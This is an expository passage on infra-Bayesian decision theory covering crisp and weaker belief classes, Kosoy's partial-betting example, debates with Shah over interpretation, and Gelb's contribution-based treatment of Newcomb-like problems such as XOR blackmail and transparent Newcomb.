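Appel and Kosoy call an infradistribution crisp if all its minimal points have λ = 1 and b = 0, which means that it comes from a credal set. Its lower expectations satisfy

E(c + af) = c + aE(f)

for any a ≥ 0 and any c that keep the payoffs in the permitted range. This is because each distribution gives c + af the value c + aμ(f), so the distribution that is worst for f is also worst for c + af. In the urn, half a bet on black plus a sure 0.2 has a lower expectation of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.475. The rule fails for negative a, because reversing a bet changes which distribution is worst. A bet on red pays 1 minus what a bet on black pays, but its lower expectation is 0.30, not 0.45.

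Conversely, any infradistribution that satisfies this equation is crisp. The theory of imprecise probability already studied such functions under the name of lower previsions.

The follow-up theory identifies three weaker properties. Each one keeps part of the equation.

| Property | Minimal points | Effect on lower expectations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | halving all payoffs halves E(f) | (3, 0; 0) and (0, 1; 0) |
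| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | halving every payoff's distance from 1 halves E(f)'s distance from 1 | (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0.1, 0.6; 0.3) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | adding 0.1 to all payoffs adds 0.1 to E(f) | (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0.8, 0.2; 0.1) |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | all three | (0.30, 0.70; 0) and (0.45, 0.55; 0) |

A set with any two of the first three properties also has the third, and is then crisp. A crisp set usually stops being crisp after an update, but an update with g = 0 keeps a belief homogeneous, and one with g = 1 keeps it cohomogeneous. The minimax regret calculation for the urn produced a C-additive set because it paired ordinary distributions with constants of 0.30 and 0.40.

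### Betting part of one's wealth

Rohin Shah, summarizing the theory for his Alignment Newsletter, worried that a belief should reflect reality as well as risk aversion. He gave the example of an infinite string of bits in which a fair coin determines the even-numbered bits and another agent chooses the odd-numbered ones. A risk-averse person who slightly suspects that this agent prefers 1s might bet on 1, but less than an expected-utility maximizer would. Treating the odd bits as entirely unknown would rule out any bet on them.

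Kosoy replied that credal sets never recommend a small bet in the simplest case, but more general sets can. Suppose a bettor has certain wealth w, values money linearly, and may stake any amount x on a single bet. Let f be the net gain per unit staked. With a credal set, the lower expectation of final wealth is

E(w + xf) = w + xE(f).

This is linear in x, so the bettor does best by staking everything if E(f) is positive and nothing if E(f) is negative. At even odds, a bet on black from the urn has a minimum expected gain of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 per unit staked, so the bettor should stake everything on black.

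Kosoy's counterexample has two outcomes, 0 and 1, and a belief generated by two a-measures whose constants are both 0. The a-measure 3δ₀ puts mass 3 on outcome 0, and δ₁ puts mass 1 on outcome 1. The bettor has wealth 1/2 and can bet at even odds. Staking x on outcome 1 leaves the bettor with 1/2 − x after outcome 0 and 1/2 + x after outcome 1.

| Stake on outcome 1 | Value under 3δ₀ | Value under δ₁ | Lower expectation |
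|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two values, 3(1/2 − x) and 1/2 + x, are equal at x = 1/4, where the lower expectation reaches its maximum of 3/4. Betting on outcome 0 would reduce the value under δ₁, which is already the lower of the two at a stake of 0. The best bet is therefore half the bettor's wealth.

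The all-or-nothing rule for credal sets holds only when starting wealth is the same in every outcome. When it differs, a credal set can recommend a partial bet as a hedge against the existing risk. Suppose a bettor who knows nothing about an urn already holds a ticket that leaves them with 0.7 after red and 0.3 after black. At even odds, they should stake 0.2 on black, which gives them 0.5 either way.

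Appel answered Shah's example differently, writing that an agent would have several hypotheses, and that one that leaves the odd bits open could coexist with another that predicts them. The agent's policy might then be to bet on the odd bits occasionally and stop if it kept losing. This explains caution over a long series of bets, but not a small stake on a single bet, because a weighted average of credal sets is itself a credal set. Suppose one hypothesis, with weight 0.9, assigns probability 0.6 to the next odd bit being 1, and another, with weight 0.1, allows any probability. The mixture allows any probability from 0.54 to 0.64, so at even odds it is best to stake everything. With equal weights, the range is 0.3 to 0.8, and it is best to stake nothing.

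### What a set claims about the world

Shah accepted the mathematics but not the interpretation. He thought that some aspect of reality should determine an agent's set of a-measures. In the betting example, he felt that the set had been chosen to rationalize a way of behaving, when the behaviour should have been worked out from the facts. He suggested leaving the philosophy alone for a while.

Using a credal set means assuming that the true distribution is one of its members. A reader of Gelb's sequence asked how an agent could assign probabilities to hypotheses if the truth is not among them. The reply was that a credal hypothesis can be a coarser description of the truth. An agent might start with a prior over exact hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each with a simpler set that contains it.

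Kosoy replied to Shah that a general set describes a fuzzy property of the true distribution, one that can hold to a greater or lesser degree. With a credal set, the agent's expected utility is at least the lower expectation if the true distribution belongs to the set, and there is no guarantee otherwise. With a more general set, the guaranteed lower bound varies with the true distribution. She added that for homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive sets, one can formally define the degree to which each distribution belongs.

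The C-additive example in the table above shows how this works. The set contains an urn with 50% red balls and a constant of 0, an urn with 80% red balls and a constant of 0.1, and their mixtures. If (μ, b) is in the completed set, then μ(f) + b is at least E(f), so the option's true expected value satisfies

μ(f) ≥ E(f) − b.

If μ is the true distribution, the agent can therefore fall short of its lower expectation by at most the constant. A bet on black has a lower expectation of 0.3, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.1.

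| True share of red balls | Smallest constant in the set | Promised value of a bet on black | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 65% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The credal set of all urns with 50% to 80% red balls would give the bet on black a lower expectation of 0.2. An agent with that belief would prefer a sure 0.25, while an agent with the fuzzy belief would bet on black. If the urn had 80% red balls, the second agent's expected payoff would be 0.05 lower than the first's. The second agent accepts this risk because it regards such an urn as only a partial member of its set.

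By this measure, even a credal set gives weaker guarantees for distributions just outside it, as with the urn that had 50% red balls. These weaker guarantees depend on payoffs staying between 0 and 1. In the follow-up theory, where payoffs have no fixed limit, a credal set guarantees nothing outside its boundary, exactly as Kosoy describes.

For an a-measure with a scale λ other than 1, the guarantee becomes μ(f) ≥ (E(f) − b)/λ. In Kosoy's betting example, E(f) is 3/4 at the best stake. The set therefore guarantees 3/4 if outcome 1 is certain and a third of that, 1/4, if outcome 0 is certain, which are exactly the amounts the bettor would have left.

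This explains what a general set guarantees, but Shah had asked where it comes from. We can answer that when the set results from an update. Suppose there is a third outcome, ruin, in which the bettor ends up with nothing whatever the stake. The original credal set contains A, under which outcome 0 is certain, and B, under which outcome 1 has probability 1/3 and ruin has probability 2/3. If the bettor learns that ruin did not occur, the raw update gives (1, 0; 0) and (0, 1/3; 0). Normalization multiplies both by 3, giving 3δ₀ and δ₁. So the belief that looked like a rationalization results from updating an ordinary credal set over three outcomes. The factor of 3 in 3δ₀ reflects that A gave the observation three times the probability that B did.

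We can construct such a history for any belief with bounded scale. First, we divide every pair by a number large enough to make λ + b at most 1. Then we add one outcome that is always worth 1, with probability b, and another that is always worth 0, with the remaining probability. The resulting distributions form a credal set on the larger outcome space, and learning that neither extra outcome occurred recovers the original belief.

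However, the constructed history need not be the real one. An agent might consider outcomes 0 and 1 both possible, have no idea how likely each is, and value money three times as much after outcome 0. That agent would also stake half its wealth, so nobody could tell from its bets whether the factor of three came from evidence or from its values. So Shah's objection does not apply to a set that an agent obtained by updating a credal set, because the facts and the agent's plan determine every pair. It still applies to someone who writes down a general set as a starting belief, since they need a reason for each scale and constant.

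### When an agent never needs the pair

Convex hulls, closures, unions and weighted averages of credal sets contain only elements with scale 1 and constant 0. In the theory so far, only updating has required more general sets. An agent that chooses a complete policy at the start and follows it does not need to update, so credal sets are enough for it.

Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses credal sets to explain learning, citing mathematical simplicity. Nothing is lost there by using them, because the definitions evaluate whole policies from the start. A hypothesis, which Gelb calls a crisp causal law, maps each policy to a credal set of distributions over infinite histories. Suppose that after some action, one environment gives a particular observation with probability 1/12 and another gives it with probability 1. A hypothesis that contains both environments and their mixtures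 then allows any probability from 1/12 to 1.

Gelb works with losses instead of utilities, so the agent minimizes its highest expected loss. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is its highest expected loss minus that of the best policy for that hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies makes this regret approach zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. If a learnable class is countable, policies that are optimal for a prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight also learn the class. These definitions and this result don't require a belief for the middle of a history.

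Credal sets can also be enough for an agent that decides step by step. The fourth part of Gelb's sequence covers decision processes in which the current state and action determine a credal set for the next state. Nature can choose any member at each step, regardless of what it chose before or would have chosen on other branches. The resulting set of environments is rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, unlike the set containing COPY and REVERSE HEADS, so the agent can find the worst case separately for each branch.

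The equation for crisp beliefs then lets the agent set aside rewards it has already received. Suppose the agent pulls twice in the bandit, where the first arm's reward probability can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second's anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and utility is the average of the two rewards. If the first pull gives a reward, the lower expectation for the next pull is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 with the first arm and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 with the second. If it doesn't, the values are 0.15 and 0.2. The past reward adds 0.5 to both arms, so it does not affect the choice. In longer problems, a discount on future rewards doesn't affect the choice either, because it multiplies the remaining value of every option by the same factor. Gelb's sequence includes an algorithm that uses this kind of reasoning to find an optimal policy over a finite number of steps.

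This separation holds when the agent knows which hypothesis is true. If it has a prior over several hypotheses, an observation also changes their weights by amounts that depend on the value of the excluded branches. The agent must then keep that value or follow a policy it chose in advance.

### What recent research uses

Recent papers on learning guarantees take the second route. A learning algorithm is a policy, since it specifies what to do after every history, and its regret covers the whole run. The algorithm can learn from observations without the infra-Bayesian update, so the hypotheses can remain credal sets.

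Kosoy's 2024 thesis on bandits gives each arm a fixed, unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls the same object an imprecise belief and evaluates it without a constant. In one of its examples, a household robot could describe its own movements with fixed probabilities, but could describe the behaviour of the people around it only with a set of distributions.

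Each round in the 2025 paper can represent a long task, with a policy for the entire episode as the single "action" and everything that happens during the episode as the "observation". For tasks with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound that grows roughly as √T over T episodes, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient. The paper uses measures with total mass below 1, but only as weights on hypotheses in a formula for how hard a class is to learn, not as part of an agent's belief about outcomes.

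The same paper also treats a credal set as a factual claim. The learner estimates what each action will lead to, and a hypothesis is compatible with that estimate if its credal set contains almost all of it. This test is deliberately one-sided, so a compatible hypothesis can be much vaguer than the estimate but not much more precise.

The linear constraints that Kosoy and Pathak use also define credal sets, since each arm's set contains every distribution whose average outcome satisfies them. For example, if rewards range from −1 to 1 and the equations fix an arm's average reward at 0.2, its credal set contains both a certain reward of 0.2 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The learner does not need to know which it faces, because both have the same expected reward.

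By contrast, the agent built by Aryal and colleagues updates its belief after every round, so it stores a-measures with scales and constants. The last part of Gelb's sequence also goes beyond credal sets, but does so to describe problems like Newcomb's.

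## Contributions: a simpler replacement for the pair

The last part of Gelb's sequence, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), goes beyond credal sets without using a constant. It replaces the pair with a contribution, a measure whose total mass is at most 1. For example, the measure (0.2, 0.5) on red and black is a contribution with total mass 0.7, and every probability distribution is a contribution with total mass 1. In the plane of signed measures, the contributions fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

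One contribution lies below another if it assigns at most as much mass to every set of outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, comparing the two on each outcome is enough. For example, (0.2, 0.5) lies below (0.5, 0.5). The zero contribution, which has no mass anywhere, lies below all the others. As with pairs, no probability distribution lies below a different one.

A set of contributions is downward closed if it contains every contribution below any of its members. Gelb uses the term supracontribution for a closed, convex, downward-closed set that contains the zero contribution. Kosoy and Appel had earlier called these sets homogenous ultracontributions in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which presents a theory of agents that reason about themselves as part of the physical universe.

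Adding everything below its members turns a credal set into a supracontribution. For urns with 50% to 90% red balls, the result contains every measure with masses r on red and k on black that satisfies

r ≤ 0.9, k ≤ 0.5 and r + k ≤ 1.

This is a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The upper completion of the same credal set was an unbounded region in three dimensions.

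### From utility to loss

As in the rest of Gelb's sequence, the agent minimizes its highest expected loss. A loss function ℓ gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the expected loss under a supracontribution is the largest value of θ(ℓ) over all contributions θ in the set. Kosoy and Appel call the change from utility to loss purely notational. Appel first wrote most of the proofs for their physicalism theory in terms of utility and found them fairly easy to convert.

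To translate a contribution θ into an a-measure, keep θ as the measure and use its missing mass, 1 − θ(1), as the constant. Let ℓ = 1 − f. The value of the pair is then

θ(f) + 1 − θ(1) = 1 − θ(1 − f) = 1 − θ(ℓ).

The contribution (0.2, 0.5) has a missing mass of 0.3, so it corresponds to (0.2, 0.5; 0.3). This is the betting rule that cancels 60% of red draws and pays 1 for each cancelled draw.

| Utility on red and black | Loss on red and black | Expected loss under (0.2, 0.5) | Value under (0.2, 0.5; 0.3) |
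|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In every row, the last two numbers add up to 1. The lowest value over a set of such pairs is therefore 1 minus the highest expected loss over the corresponding contributions, so both descriptions rank policies the same way.

The missing mass adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as a loss of 0, or a utility of 1. A reader of Gelb's post had interpreted measures with total mass below 1 the opposite way, treating them as lower bounds on probabilities and assuming the worst case. On that interpretation, (0.2, 0.5) stands for all distributions that give red at least 0.2 and black at least 0.5. A bet on red is then worth 0.2, whereas it is worth 0.5 if (0.2, 0.5) is read as a contribution.

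### Downward closure replaces upper completion

Removing mass from a contribution cannot increase its expected loss, because losses are never negative. Downward closure therefore leaves the worst case unchanged, as upper completion did for pairs.

In fact, shrinking a contribution is the same operation as adding a particular kind of sa-measure. Let κ be the mass removed from θ. The measure in the corresponding pair decreases by κ, and the constant increases by κ(1), the total mass of κ. This adds the pair

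(−κ, κ(1)),

which is an sa-measure because its constant equals its negative mass. For example, shrinking (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5) removes a mass of 0.3 from red, which adds (−0.3, 0; 0.3) to the pair. The same addition showed earlier why the 2020 theory needed signed measures. With contributions, one can describe the step without them.

Downward closure also adds every contribution that can be reached by adding an sa-measure. Suppose that adding an sa-measure to the pair for one contribution gives the pair for another. Scale and constant add up to 1 in both pairs, so the sa-measure's constant must equal the net mass it removes. But that constant must also be at least the sa-measure's entire negative mass. Both conditions hold only if the sa-measure has no positive mass, so the second contribution lies below the first.

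The minimal points of the old theory become maximal contributions, which lie below no other member of the set. In the pentagon, these are the points on the segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), so the original credal set is still recoverable.

Several conditions on infradistributions now hold automatically. No contribution has negative mass, no scale exceeds 1, and the constant function 1 always has the value 1. The other half of normalization, E(0) = 0, requires some pair with a constant of 0, so the set must contain a probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel call such a set a homogenous ultradistribution. Gelb does not require a probability distribution, because sets without one are useful for modelling predictions.

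### Degrees of membership

A supracontribution can partly contain a probability distribution μ. Gelb defines the degree to which μ belongs as the largest p between 0 and 1 for which the scaled measure pμ is in the set. This definition makes precise the idea of a fuzzy property, which Kosoy had used to defend sets more general than credal sets.

An urn with 30% red balls is outside the credal set of urns with 50% to 90% red. Scaling (0.3, 0.7) by 5/7 gives about (0.214, 0.5), which is on the edge of the pentagon, so the urn belongs to the set to degree 5/7.

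A positive degree p guarantees that the expected loss under μ is at most the set's worst-case loss divided by p, because pμ is in the set and so its expected loss is at most the worst-case loss. In the pentagon, a bet on red has a worst-case expected loss of 0.5. Dividing this by 5/7 gives 0.7, which is exactly the bet's expected loss with 30% red balls. A degree of 0 gives no guarantee. If the set contains only urns with no black balls, any urn with a black ball has degree 0.

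The reader who had been using such measures as lower bounds also pointed out that a contribution is equivalent to a probability distribution with a weight. For example, (0.2, 0.5) is the distribution (2/7, 5/7) with weight 0.7. The correspondence fails only at zero, where the choice of distribution makes no difference. Joe Halpern and Samantha Leung had already studied sets of weighted distributions, and the reader asked whether their decision rule was the same as the infra-Bayesian one. The answer was that they minimize weighted regret, whereas infra-Bayesian theory uses a weighted form of maximin expected utility. According to the reply, minimax regret works poorly with learning, because in problems with several states a learner needs too much data to keep its regret low against an adversary.

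### What the restriction leaves out

Contributions cover only pairs with λ + b = 1. They therefore exclude the betting example {3δ₀, δ₁}, because 3δ₀ has λ = 3 and b = 0. They also exclude the C-additive set containing (0.8, 0.2; 0.1), because that pair has λ + b = 1.1.

In the follow-up theory, supracontributions that contain a probability distribution correspond to cohomogeneous beliefs. The word "homogenous" fits when working with losses, because halving every loss halves the expected loss.

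Updating on an observation can take a belief out of this class. In the earlier example with J and K, where outcome 3 was worth 0.8, the normalized update gave K a scale of 1.081 and a constant of 0, and no contribution corresponds to that pair.

One can still avoid the pair by skipping normalization and adding an outcome whose loss is always 1. The raw update of J was (0.4, 0.1; 0.4), where λ + b is 0.9. Assigning the remaining 0.1 to the new outcome gives the contribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), whose missing mass is 0.4. K similarly becomes (0.1, 0.7, 0.04). A bet on outcome 2 then has an expected loss of 0.5 under J and 0.14 under K, so its worst-case value is 0.5, the same as before the observation. The missing mass equals the constant b, and the extra outcome holds the part of the excluded branch's mass that earned no reward.

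The pair therefore remains convenient for an agent that updates and normalizes after every observation. Aryal and colleagues still used it in 2026, and gave the offset as the reason their method is more than a direct application of credal sets.

### Using missing mass for failed predictions

Gelb uses contributions to describe Newcomb-like problems, in which someone predicts the agent's policy. A semi-environment is like an ordinary environment but gives a contribution over the next observation instead of a probability distribution, so some mass may be lost at each step. A semi-environment and a policy together determine a contribution over complete histories.

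In Gelb's model of these problems, a hidden state contains the predicted policy and the observations so far. The prediction can initially be any policy, with no probabilities assigned. As long as the agent acts as predicted, the next observation has the probabilities given in the problem. If the agent does something else, all the mass on that branch disappears. Gelb interprets the missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. At the end of each episode, the prediction becomes unspecified again, so the agent can face the problem repeatedly and learn from it.

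A false prediction can therefore only reduce the expected loss on the branches where the agent contradicts it. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, if the agent takes both boxes after a prediction of one-boxing, no mass is left, so the expected loss is 0. The worst case for two-boxing is the correct prediction, which leaves the agent with only $1,000. The 2020 theory treats contradictions similarly, by sending the agent to Nirvana, but Nirvana is infinitely good, while a contradiction here is only as good as the best permitted outcome.

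XOR blackmail shows how part of the mass can disappear. There is a 1% chance that a house has termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict the owner's policy. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner will refuse. Loss is measured in millions of dollars, so it is 0.001 for the payment and 1 for the termite damage.

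| Owner's policy | Prediction | Mass left | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | pay | 1 | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 |
| Pay | refuse | 0.99 | 0 |
| Refuse | refuse | 1 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | pay | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the owner refuses but the prediction is "pay", the letter arrives when there are no termites, which has probability 0.99. The refusal then contradicts the prediction, which removes this outcome and leaves only the 0.01 with termites and no letter. If the owner pays but the prediction is "refuse", the letter arrives only when there are termites, and the payment removes that 0.01.

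The worst-case expected loss is 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the owner refuses. This is the right policy because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since payment after a letter is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, but it also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Gelb's model gives the better policy in both problems.

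The result depends on counting missing mass as zero loss. If it counted as a loss of 1, the last row would have an expected loss of 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and the owner would pay. Rescaling the remaining mass to 1 would cause the same mistake, because all of that mass has a loss of 1. Written as a pair, the last row has a constant of 0.99, which keeps an inconsistent prediction from dominating the worst case.

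### Predictions that the agent cannot contradict

This method fails when an agent's policy differs from a false prediction only in situations that the prediction prevents. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first box always holds $1,000. Omega puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full.

An agent might take only the second box if it is full, but both boxes if the second is empty. If Omega predicts that the agent always takes both, the second box is empty, so the agent takes both, as predicted, and gets $1,000. It would have contradicted the prediction only if it had seen a full box, so no mass disappears. Its worst-case loss is 0.999, the same as for an agent that always takes both. The model therefore scores the two policies equally, even though the first would earn $1 million from a real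 perfect predictor.

Gelb excludes such cases with a condition called pseudocausality. It requires some optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal if all its possible outcomes are consistent with the actions of π*. The transparent version fails this condition. Always taking both boxes is not optimal, but it leads only to an empty box, where the better policy would also take both. For problems that meet the condition, Gelb proves that the lowest worst-case loss in the repeated model approaches the lowest loss in the original problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Policies that are optimal in the model in this limit are also optimal in the original problem.

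Adding a little noise solves the transparent version. Suppose Omega fills the second box with probability 0.1 even when it predicts that the agent would take both. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full then has a 10% chance of contradicting each false prediction. Gelb rescales the losses so that receiving both prizes has a loss of 0 and receiving nothing has a loss of 1. The table gives the worst-case average loss per episode.

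| Number of episodes | Always take both | Take only a full second box, otherwise both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.348 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.035 |

For the second policy, every false prediction multiplies the remaining mass by 0.9. Over 100 episodes, the worst case has nine false predictions. More false predictions would increase the average loss on the surviving histories but remove too much mass. As the number of episodes grows, the worst case approaches about 0.001, the loss from receiving $1 million without the extra $1,000. The agent therefore needs both noise and repetition to have a reason to take only the full box.

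### Which sets suit which purpose

Kosoy compared the different kinds of sets in the same forum reply where she credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with the update rule. She wrote it after the physicalism theory of 2021 and before she published her results on bandits in 2024. Cohomogeneous beliefs, the kind contributions describe, seemed to her to work better than credal sets for physicalism. For learning, her early results pointed to a class even narrower than credal sets, which she called affine. "Affine" here refers to credal sets defined by linear equations and is unrelated to the constant in an affine measure.

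Physicalism requires restricting a belief to the possibilities consistent with a policy. Kosoy and Appel do this by keeping only the contributions with no mass outside those possibilities. In the pentagon, restricting the belief to red leaves every contribution from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0). The original credal set has no member with all its mass on red, so the same restriction would leave it empty.

In a logic built on infra-Bayesian beliefs, "and" means taking the intersection of two sets. Kosoy wrote that cohomogeneous beliefs make this operation continuous, while affine ones might allow efficient algorithms. She did not know whether it was possible to combine these advantages.

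Contributions help keep intersections continuous when there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose one belief is that at least 51% of the balls in an urn are red, and another is that at most 50% are. The two credal sets are disjoint, but they would share a distribution if the first bound were lowered to 50%. The corresponding supracontributions already share everything below (0.5, 0.49), and this point approaches (0.5, 0.5) as the gap closes. On an infinite outcome space, the intersection can still jump. The set of contributions with mass only at 1/n and the set with mass only at 0 share only zero for every n, but the two sets become identical in the limit.

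Kosoy and Pathak partly fulfilled the hope for efficient algorithms in 2026, when they published a fast learner that uses credal sets defined by linear constraints.
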